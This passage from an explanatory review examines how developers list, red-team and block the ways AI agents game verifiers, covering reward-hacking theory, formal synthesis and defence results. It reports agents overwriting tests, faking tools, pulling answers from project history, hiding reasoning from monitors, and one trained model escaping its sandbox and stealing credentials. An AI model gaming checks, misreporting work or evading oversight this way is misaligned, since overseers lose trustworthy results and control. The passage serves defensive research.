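The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than they look, because these features varied only between the five original sets, and other differences between the sets could be responsible. The choice of harm was part of the experiment, and it mattered nearly as much as the choice of model to attack. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery".

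The study concerned harmful answers, but the same thing could easily happen when models attack a verifier. The KernelBench prompt, for example, may have steered the blind attackers away from the reference's running time. A developer could use a list of routes to write better instructions, such as by giving each attacker a different entry. Giving every attacker the same example might raise the success rate but make the attacks more alike. The experiment didn't measure how many different routes the attackers found.

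### Listing, attacking and combining them

In the comparison below, "hybrids" means BenchJack and quality-diversity search, which both start from a list or a grid and then attack. The entries for listing are based mostly on indirect evidence and worked examples. The entries for red-teaming and BenchJack are based largely on direct tests, but quality-diversity search has been tested only on harmful prompts.

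| | Listing | Red-teaming | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Can start as soon as there is a draft specification | Needs a verifier that runs | The list can start with the draft; the attacks need a verifier that runs |
| Cost | Analysts' time, plus a test of each entry | Grows with the number of attempts; Zeng and colleagues spent an average of $1.45 to $4.42 per task on attacks and repairs together | Drawing up the list or grid once, then attacks on each new system |
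| What the attacker must know | What the optimizer can reach and what the authors intended | The task and how to recognise a correct answer; the verifier's code helps greatly | The flaw classes or grid, and for BenchJack the verifier's code |
| Grade of anticipation | Usually a flaw class, sometimes a route | A working exploit | A working exploit, filed under a flaw class or cell |
| Blind spots | Resources nobody listed, and entries nobody tested | Routes beyond the attacker's ability, instructions or patience | Anything outside the classes or the grid, and cells where the search failed |

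## Can a list of unintended solutions be complete?

A list of unintended solutions can't be complete for most AI systems, because the optimizer can use anything within its reach, including things the list's author didn't think of. The exceptions are formal models small enough for a computer to check every possibility. For other systems, a developer can at least estimate how often the optimizer will do something new.

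### Options that nobody considered

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the basic problem an unforeseen maximum. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains it roughly as follows. A programmer gives an AI system a measure to maximise. The programmer considers the options that come to mind, sees that the highest-scoring one is also good, and concludes that maximising the measure is safe. But the system searches a larger set of options, and if one of them scores higher and is much worse, the system will choose it.

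The entry's example comes from a 2009 conference, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for improvements in how well it compresses its sensory data. He expected this to motivate science and art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the system would instead build a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses until the key is revealed, when it compresses to almost nothing, so every revealed key earns a large reward.

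Arbital suggests that people overlook such options because they search for solutions they would like. AFD's inverted question is meant to correct for this habit.

Blocking a bad option may not help much either. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an imaginary AI meant to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise this, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts to research a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs, it considers paying humans to do it. Whatever made the first option score well usually makes similar options score well too, so the next-best option tends to resemble the one just blocked. Similarly, when developers blocked the Qwen agents' route to GitHub, the agents tried other commands.

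The argument holds only if the system is searching for anything that leads to the goal, the setting is too complicated for anyone to describe all the neighbours of a blocked option, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because somebody who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and be sure that none of them does the same job.

A commenter on the entry, identified only as Paul, doubts that the problem will arise in this form. He thinks a system that maximises something crude, minus a list of penalties, is so obviously unworkable that reasonable people will build something else. But developers of test suites and benchmarks do add patches, with mixed results. Zhong and colleagues' repairs stopped every measured attack on the KernelBench task but not on Terminal Bench. So a patch doesn't always lead to another exploit, at least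 not one that the same attacker can find.

### Can a weaker player list a stronger player's moves?

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes a related argument using chess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play at least as well by copying it, so a weaker player can't predict all its moves. The entry adds that a less capable searcher may also surprise people if it searches where they have difficulty looking. Sims's falling creatures are an example, since evolution in a simulator is no more capable than the person who wrote the simulator.

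But predicting a choice is harder than listing the options. Even a beginner can list every legal move in a chess position, and that list will include Deep Blue's next move. The argument works against lists only if nobody can enumerate the options.

GreaterWrong's *real is rich* describes chess as a physical event. A player in a real room could annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, switch pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A list of legal chess moves would include none of these actions.

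Some solutions might be impossible to recognise even when they are described in full. LessWrong's page on *strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th would cool their houses. They could suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even if they saw an exact blueprint, they wouldn't expect the machine to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. The page also limits this argument, since chemistry is understood well enough that even a vastly more intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

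### Old flaws, new exploits

A defender of lists can reply that the same kinds of flaw recur even when the exploits are new. Most ways to cheat at real-world chess involve the opponent, the equipment or the officials, and an organiser could list those three categories without predicting which bribe a player might offer.

Yudkowsky's side partly agrees. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* defends naming kinds of problem in advance, because an AI system may behave well until its abilities pass some threshold and then behave worse. "Unforeseen maximum" is itself a class of flaw, though an extremely broad one. So the disagreement is mostly about which of the three grades of anticipation a list can reach.

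The case against lists is strongest for working exploits, because an exploit depends on details of the system that the developer may learn only by running a search.

Whether a list of routes can be complete depends on whether anyone understands the resource each route uses. Schmidhuber missed a route for gaming his own measure, but Yudkowsky named it during the same session, so a person could find it. In the recorded cases, engineers also understood radio waves, number overflow and shared memory long before optimizers exploited them, so none of these cases resembles the air conditioner. But people can only write up a case once they understand it, so the records would be unlikely to include a case like the air conditioner.

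The reply works best for flaw classes, provided the classes are narrow enough to exclude something. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) divides reward hacking into six categories. One is direct interference with the reward mechanism, which a developer can inspect. Another, "objective misalignment", is described as systematic behavioural deviation, which could cover nearly every case and so is bound to recur. Similarly, the list of ways to win at real-world chess ends with achieving the purpose of winning by "some entirely different path", which makes the list complete but gives the organiser nothing specific to check.

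Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove from five assumptions that the share of quality dimensions an evaluation covers declines towards zero as an agent gains tools. The dimensions multiply with combinations of tools, while the resources used for evaluation grow at most in proportion to the number of tools. This is a serious problem for anyone who checks combinations one at a time, but less so for someone who can remove many of them with one design change, as Zeng and colleagues did when they moved the verifier out of the agent's reach.

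### When is a score safe to optimise?

If a score could never reward the wrong thing, a developer wouldn't need a list. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such scores exist. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the score that the system actually optimises. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

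J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy ranks π above π′, while the true reward ranks π′ above π. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy can give two policies the same score even when one is better under the true reward, but it never scores the worse one higher.

Suppose a cleaning robot picks one of three policies each morning. The proxy is an inspection that awards 10 points for a spotless floor and nothing otherwise.

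| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole floor | 10 | 10 |
| Clean half the floor | 6 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards are highest for cleaning the whole floor. The true reward is higher for cleaning half the floor than for doing nothing, while the proxy is the same for both. The two rewards don't rank any of the three pairs of policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is unhackable on these three policies.

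Suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the whole floor on heads and doing nothing on tails. This policy averages 5 on both the true reward and the proxy. Cleaning half the floor every day earns a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 0. The coin toss scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so adding this one policy makes the proxy hackable. A biased coin has the same effect if it lands heads more than 0 but less than 60 percent of the time.

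Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose the set of policies contains some policy together with all sufficiently similar ones, so that the robot can adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction. Then a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. (The exception is a true reward that is indifferent between all the policies.)

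The result holds even if we consider only good policies. Suppose one robot cleans the whole floor on 90 percent of days and does nothing on the rest, for a true reward of 9 and a proxy reward of 9. Another cleans the whole floor on 89 percent of days and half of it on the rest, for a true reward of 9.56 and a proxy reward of 8.9. Both score close to the best possible, but the worse one gets the higher proxy reward.

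For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies without copying the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These points must not all lie on one line. Two points always do, so if the true reward ranks one of two policies above the other, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with that ranking or be hackable. The robot's three policies are therefore the fewest for which such a proxy can exist.

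### What the theorem means for a list

The theorem implies that a developer can't expect to make a rough score strictly unhackable by adding penalties from a list, unless the repaired score ranks the policies exactly as intended or the system has only a limited set of policies. Even then, an unlisted policy may break the guarantee, as the coin toss did.

But the theorem doesn't show that a useful list must be long. In the robot example, infinitely many coin biases make the proxy hackable, yet a single entry, "the robot may do nothing on some days", describes them all.

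It also does not show that optimisation will go wrong. The highest-scoring policy in the example is still to clean the whole floor every day. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any disagreement between the two rewards, however unlikely the optimiser is to encounter it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might technically have a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. The existence of that policy makes the dishwashing score hackable, even though the agent is very unlikely to find it.

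*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition. It starts with a base policy, such as a system's current behaviour, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy counts as hackable if a policy optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the robot currently picks among its three policies with equal probability, for an average true reward of about 5.3. Optimising the inspection score raises the true reward to 10, so the proxy isn't hackable by this definition, although it is hackable under the stricter one once random policies are allowed.

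### Where a complete list is possible

Skalse and colleagues also describe an example small enough to check completely. A robot can clean or ignore each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives 2³ = 8 policies and 28 pairs of policies to compare. The owner values all the rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy ranks exactly one pair in the opposite order from the owner, because it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it reverses no pairs. Both results are complete because the model includes no other policies.

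Computers can do the same for much larger models. In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a specification in formal logic, and software generates a program, called a controller, that provably satisfies it. The specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the controller. The software treats the task as a game and looks for a strategy that delivers the guarantees against every environment that meets the assumptions. Engineers often use a restricted logic called GR(1), which makes this search fast enough to be practical.

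The result can still be an unintended solution. The specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", which is true whenever the assumptions fail. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification by making the environment break an assumption.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a maze of six cells in two rows, joined only through the middle column. The first robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the second robot keeps returning to the other two corners, so it will never block the middle for good. A sensible controller would wait for the second robot to pass. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a controller that waits until the second robot has moved to the upper row, then stays in the lower left corner forever. The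 second robot can no longer return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the specification is satisfied. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such solutions.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, had the same problem with a real robot. They assumed that the station sensor wouldn't change while the forklift stood still, and that the forklift would eventually leave a station if it drove forward. The controller drove forward and, if it was still at the station one step later, stopped forever. The environment then couldn't get the forklift out of the station, as the second assumption required. Maoz and Ringert found the cause by having their tool label each of the controller's moves with its purpose, such as stopping the environment from meeting an assumption. That controller had 80 states. Later ones had thousands,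 too many to inspect by hand.

### Asking whether the controller can cheat

Researchers call a specification well-separated if the controller cannot force the environment to break its assumptions. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe an automatic test for this:

1. Keep the assumptions about the environment.
2. Remove every restriction on the controller.
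3. Replace the controller's goal with one that is impossible to achieve.
4. Run the ordinary synthesis algorithm.

Since the controller can't win honestly, any winning strategy must break an assumption. If the algorithm finds such a strategy from a state that the environment can reach, the specification isn't well-separated. If it finds none, it has proved that this flaw is absent. The search is much like the inverted question in AFD, except that a computer checks every case in the model. It reaches the strongest grade of anticipation because any strategy it returns is a working exploit within the model.

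Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran such a check on 79 specifications and found that the flaw was common. Their tool also identifies a minimal set of assumptions that causes it, so an engineer knows which lines to rewrite.

Other researchers prevent the exploit instead of reporting it. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm accepts a controller only if, at every point, the environment can still meet its assumptions. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also generate controllers that don't take advantage of the flaw. According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), the problem can't arise if the environment can meet its assumptions regardless of what the system does. Putting a verifier where the agent can't touch it applies the same idea.

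Passing the test doesn't rule out other flaws. Conner and colleagues found that some controllers satisfied their specifications but could enter cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software therefore checks each finished controller for deadlocks, such cycles, and violations of the expected sequence of actions and outcomes. They prove that, given their assumptions about how the software explores the controller, it detects every instance of these defects, but the list of defects still came from people.

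### The proof covers the model, not the machine

Maoz and Ringert's forklift also shows that a controller with a correct proof can fail in a real room. An early specification assumed that the forklift's distance sensor would detect no obstacle after a turn. The controller looked fine on inspection, but on the real floor the forklift drove into a corner, turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped.

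Sensor errors also broke assumptions that the proof depended on, so its guarantees no longer held. In one version, the station sensor detected a station that wasn't there. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading showed no station. This broke the assumption that the reading wouldn't change while the forklift stood still, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping. Unsteady distance readings broke another assumption, about how many obstacles the forklift could meet between stations, and it then kept driving forward without stopping for obstacles.

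Learning systems that train in a simulator face a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real world. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy don't guarantee an unexploitable simulator. The paper also derives a safe planning horizon, within which a relaxed form of unexploitability holds.

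An exhaustive search of a model therefore cannot find a resource that the model leaves out. Bird and Layzell could have checked every circuit in a simulation that didn't model radio waves and still not found the one that worked as a radio.

### Estimating what a list misses

When nobody can enumerate the possibilities, a developer can still estimate how many surprises remain by counting the rare ones so far. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will belong to a class nobody has seen yet:

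number of classes seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations.

Suppose a red team has recorded 100 successful exploits and sorted them into classes, and six of those classes contain only one exploit each. The estimated chance that the next exploit belongs to a new class is 6/100, or 6 percent, because six of the 100 exploits would have looked new when compared with the other 99. If the attackers continue in the same way, the developer should expect at most about three new classes among the next 50 exploits.

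Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In testing, a fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program or the error it triggers. The method is useful even if the fuzzer finds no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimated probability of the next input belonging to a new species is then an upper bound on the probability that it exposes an error, because any input that did so would belong to a new species.

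The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next exploit belongs to a new class, which is different from recall, the share of all classes already found. A 6 percent chance of a new class could mean that one missing class accounts for 6 percent of exploits, or that 60 missing classes account for 0.1 percent each. If the developer has already found 20 classes, recall is 95 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. Ecologists use separate methods to estimate the total number of species.

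The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the classes. The same 100 exploits might include no singletons when sorted into eight broad flaw classes, but a dozen singletons when sorted into detailed routes. The estimate is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of classes.

### When the estimate expires

The estimate assumes that future observations come from the same source as past ones. A fuzzer that learns from its earlier inputs does not fully satisfy this assumption. Böhme tested the method with such a fuzzer on six programs, for 8.2 months of total running time. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. These results are encouraging, but the fuzzer's general method stayed the same throughout, whereas an AI developer may change three things that matter.

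**The optimizer.** A new model may often find exploits that the old one never found, as Rajan saw when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4. Further training can also make the estimate misleading. If a learning agent repeats one rewarded exploit 900 more times, the estimate drops from 6/100 to 6/1,000. The lower estimate may correctly describe what this agent will do next, but a different agent could find as many new exploits as before.

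Exploits that need a new tool, such as web access, could not have appeared in a sample collected before the tool was added, however large the sample.

Suppose a repair to the verifier blocks the common classes, which account for 90 of the 100 exploits, and the remaining ten include all six singletons. The repair may make successful exploits much rarer, but the chance that the next one will be new rises from 6 percent to 60 percent (6/10), even if the attackers change nothing else.

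After any of these changes, the developer has to collect a new sample.

### What a developer may claim

A developer can claim a complete list of unintended solutions for the house with three rooms. For a synthesised controller, the developer has to specify which model and which flaw the claim covers, as in "In this model, no controller can win by forcing the environment to break its assumptions."

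For a language-model agent working on real software, the developer can claim only to have completed a stated search. The developer might write, "We checked these eight flaw classes against every file, process and tool that we know the agent can reach. This model, using these tools against this verifier, produced 100 exploits, and six of our classes appeared only once. We therefore expect about 6 percent of its next exploits to belong to a class we haven't seen." Someone else could check each part of this statement, including the inventory of what the agent can reach, where omissions are most likely.

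## What should a developer do with the list, and can it do harm?

Suppose one entry on a developer's list reads, "The agent may copy the reference solution, which is in a folder on the same machine." The developer can respond in four ways:

- Forbid the route, by telling the agent not to open the folder.
- Detect it, by logging every access to the folder and reviewing those runs.
- Block it, by making the verifier reject answers that match the reference too closely.
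- Remove the resource, by moving the folder somewhere the agent can't reach.

The first takes a minute but depends on the agent's cooperation. The last may mean rebuilding the test environment.

### Forbidding a route

In 2025 METR tested whether asking an agent not to game a task would stop it. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Share gamed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
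| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which is consistent with METR making 20 attempts with each wording. If so, 80 and 95 percent differ by only three attempts, and the second wording may not have made the behaviour more common. But no wording came close to stopping it.

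More detailed instructions can work much better. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written description, so any program that passes must violate the description. On one set of short tasks, GPT-5 gamed up to 92 percent under loose wording. The strictest prompt told models to look for faulty tests, stop if they found one, and not change their code just to pass. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent, but the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell only to 33 percent. On repairs to real software, similar strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

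Giving the model an alternative to gaming helped more on those repairs. When models could end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Anthropic has given later models similar tests that have no honest solution. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, and from the technology site All Things How.

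| Model | Kind of impossible task | No warning | Warned not to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Programming | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical desktop | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a graphical desktop | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The two newer models responded to the warning more than Opus 4.6, which gamed the desktop tasks more often with the warning than without it. All three date from the first half of 2026, so current models may respond differently.

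A general ban may fail because the agent doesn't regard what it is doing as cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 percent of the gaming episodes from models that show their reasoning included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. A developer who has listed a route can name the file or action to forbid, which leaves less room for such justifications. Roth and colleagues' warnings worked best when they were this specific.

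### Detecting it

A developer can turn a listed route into a rule for searching logs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses rules that flag a run if, for example, the agent reads a folder of grading data or changes a protected file. A manual review of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a review of 50 unflagged runs found no gaming. However, such rules can't be expected to catch a route that nobody listed.

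A language model that reads the whole record might catch unlisted routes too. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86 to 89 percent of gaming on short problems. On repairs to real software, Sonnet 4 detected 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 57 to 65 percent. In one case Opus 4 missed, the agent had justified the wrong behaviour as support for older versions of the software.

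Detection also becomes less reliable if developers train against it. Rogero reports that when developers include a monitor of the model's reasoning in the training reward, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep gaming the specification.

### Blocking it in the verifier

The virtual-display task from the terminal audit shows why blocking routes one at a time can fail. Agents passed it with fake software packages, a fake display process or a fake version of the tool that reports screen resolutions. Zhong and colleagues point out that checking whether the reporting tool is genuine would leave the other two routes open. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the three routes as a fake tool, overwritten test files and hard-coded output, so there may have been more than three.

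The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a case that needed more than one fix. The team was training agents to repair software from public projects, and the official repair was often in the project's later history. The team removed the links and labels that led to it, but later in training, agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history with other tools. Agents need the network to read documentation and install packages, so the team didn't cut it off completely. It blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with certain network keywords, and told the agent what it had done wrong.

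After improving this rule, the team inspected runs by hand and found that the gaming had effectively stopped. Rogero's summary describes agents working around blocked commands, but in the team's own account the workarounds came after the history was removed and before the command rule was introduced.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a similar block that was in place throughout training. When the developers lifted it for a test, the agent's score fell slightly. They think the agent had never learned to use the forbidden commands well. If so, blocking commands early would be more valuable than blocking them late.

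If developers don't fix known ways to game training environments, the training may cause wider damage. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model in 80 environments that they knew agents could game. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model then broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

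Because developers won't prevent all gaming, Qi and colleagues also recommend inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that gaming is acceptable. A model that games then earns reward without disobeying. If that is why the method works, a developer who forbids a way of gaming during training but leaves it possible may do harm, because the model can earn reward by disobeying. Rogero notes that researchers don't yet understand the method well.

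### Checking that honest solutions still pass

A patch can be too strict, which is why the hacker-fixer loop includes a solver. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced this solver with one fixed reference solution. The fixer then blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, even though the task instructions demonstrate its use. The reference solution didn't use the function, so it still passed and the problem wasn't detected.

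These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| KernelBench verifier | Attacks without a hint that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% |
| After relaxing two defences | 0% | 98% |

The attack success rate can't distinguish the second verifier from the third. A verifier that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a developer should always report both the attack success rate and the share of honest solutions accepted.

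Even a proper solver misses some patches that reject honest solutions. On Terminal Bench, where a model attempted each patched task, the share of honest attempts accepted still fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In a task that involved debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking success, but it also rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a common safeguard against overfitting. One successful solution shows only that a task is still possible, so the check should include several solutions that work in different ways.

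### Removing the resource

All three fakes in the virtual-display task relied on the agent's control of the machine that the tests inspected. A verifier could instead copy only the agent's configuration file to a clean machine with genuine software and test it there. This separation would leave behind the three fakes, along with any others on the agent's machine that nobody had thought of. Separation blocks many exploits by removing a resource they all need, and the developer only has to identify that resource. This probably explains why separation alone stopped most attacks based on known exploits in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

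*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured four defences separately and together, averaged over all its models and tasks:

| Defence | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names or intermediate values | 5.2% |
| Verify each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Remove access to unnecessary files | 4.1% |
| Put the grader outside the agent's environment, with strict checks on its inputs | 3.8% |
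| All four | 0.8% |

The two defences that mainly remove resources did best individually. If each defence had cut gaming by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, all four together would have left about 1.3 percent. The actual figure was lower, so the defences apparently didn't just stop the same exploits. Agents completed 82.8 percent of tasks with all four and 83.2 percent with none, not a significant difference. The paper still predicts diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

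Other teams have found that removing resources can make honest work harder:

- In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero but also lowered honest performance on the original benchmark. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance, but agents could still write code that recognised particular tests.
- One of the two defences that Zhong and colleagues had to relax on KernelBench ran programs in isolated processes. It had broken honest programs that connected directly to one of Nvidia's mathematics libraries.
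- The Qwen team's agents needed the network for legitimate work.

A developer also has to find every copy of the resource. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models recovered answers from a project's history, leftover build files and a duplicate source folder. The developers removed all of these and installed copies of the projects, but only after models had exploited such copies. An analyst listing resources before training could have asked where else on the machine the answer was stored.

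Removing the answer doesn't stop agents from looking for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects. Gui had deleted the later history, cut off the network and prevented the agents from changing files. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the project's history, then in its internal storage, then across the whole disk. The defences held, but Gui points out that the same search on a developer's own computer could reach private files and passwords. Logging is still useful after a developer has closed a route, because it shows which agents would try that route elsewhere.

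### Can a list teach the behaviour?

A published list of ways to game a verifier may end up in language models' training data. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of fictional documents, one claiming that Claude always games its reward when it can and the other claiming that it never does. Neither set included examples of gaming.

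The team trained models on 149.9 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the first set or 92.3 million of the second, going through the documents three times. It then tested the models on tasks that tempted them to game. These are the gaming rates for the two most capable models:

| Model | Before | After "Claude always games" | After "Claude never games" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
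| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The effect wasn't universal. One other model gamed no more after the first set, and another gamed no less after the second.

More serious gaming was rare. After further training that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to replace the tests in 0.09 percent of programming tasks, compared with 0.02 percent for the model trained on neither set. More realistic training afterwards reduced this rate to zero or nearly zero, although slight increases in milder gaming remained.

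The documents made claims about how Claude behaves, whereas a developer's list describes weaknesses in a verifier. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reading about a route teaches a model to use it. Both sets also used words related to gaming about equally often but mostly had opposite effects, so mentioning the subject isn't enough to cause the behaviour. The amount of text matters too, and the first set was tens of thousands of times longer than a list of 40 routes with 50 words each (about 2,000 words). Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they don't indicate an immediate safety concern for current models.

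A more immediate risk is that the agent reads the list while working on the task. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on unrepaired verifiers, attackers with descriptions of known exploits succeeded more often than attackers who had only the task. These attackers had instructions to game the task, so an ordinary agent might not use the information. Still, it could use a list stored in the project folder, so the developer should keep the list where the agent can't read it.

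Developers can also keep lists out of training data and limit who sees them. Part of the grader for *Reward Hacking Benchmark* was to be released only to people who accept an access agreement. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, responds to Hu and colleagues' experiment. It recommends limiting public discussion of highly novel, non-obvious or catastrophic threats, but otherwise supports open sharing. Nobody appears to have tested whether leaving lists out of training data reduces gaming.

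Keeping the list secret prevents other developers from fixing flaws they don't know about. One compromise is to repair the verifier before publishing the list. After Zeng and colleagues made full repairs, the descriptions no longer gave attackers an advantage.

### False assurance and wasted effort

People tend to trust a tidy list too much, and a good test result can add to that trust. In the KernelBench loop, the success rate of publicly known exploits reached zero by the eighth round, but the hacker was still finding new ones when the run ended after 14 rounds. A developer who tested only the known exploits would have seen a perfect score from the eighth round on.

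A search can also miss cases because it doesn't cover all the records. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search, which used an AI agent to save time, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company noticed these transcripts while preparing others to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A developer should therefore record which logs, files and tools a search covered, so that others can look for gaps.

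It is better to try each entry against the verifier before patching it, because patching routes that don't work wastes effort and can cause the verifier to reject honest solutions. Suppose a list has 40 entries, of which only 10 work, and each patch has an independent 1 percent chance of rejecting any given honest solution. Patching all 40 would reject about 33 percent of honest solutions, while patching only the 10 that work would reject about 10 percent. The other 30 can stay on the list for retesting when the agent gets a new tool or a stronger model replaces it.
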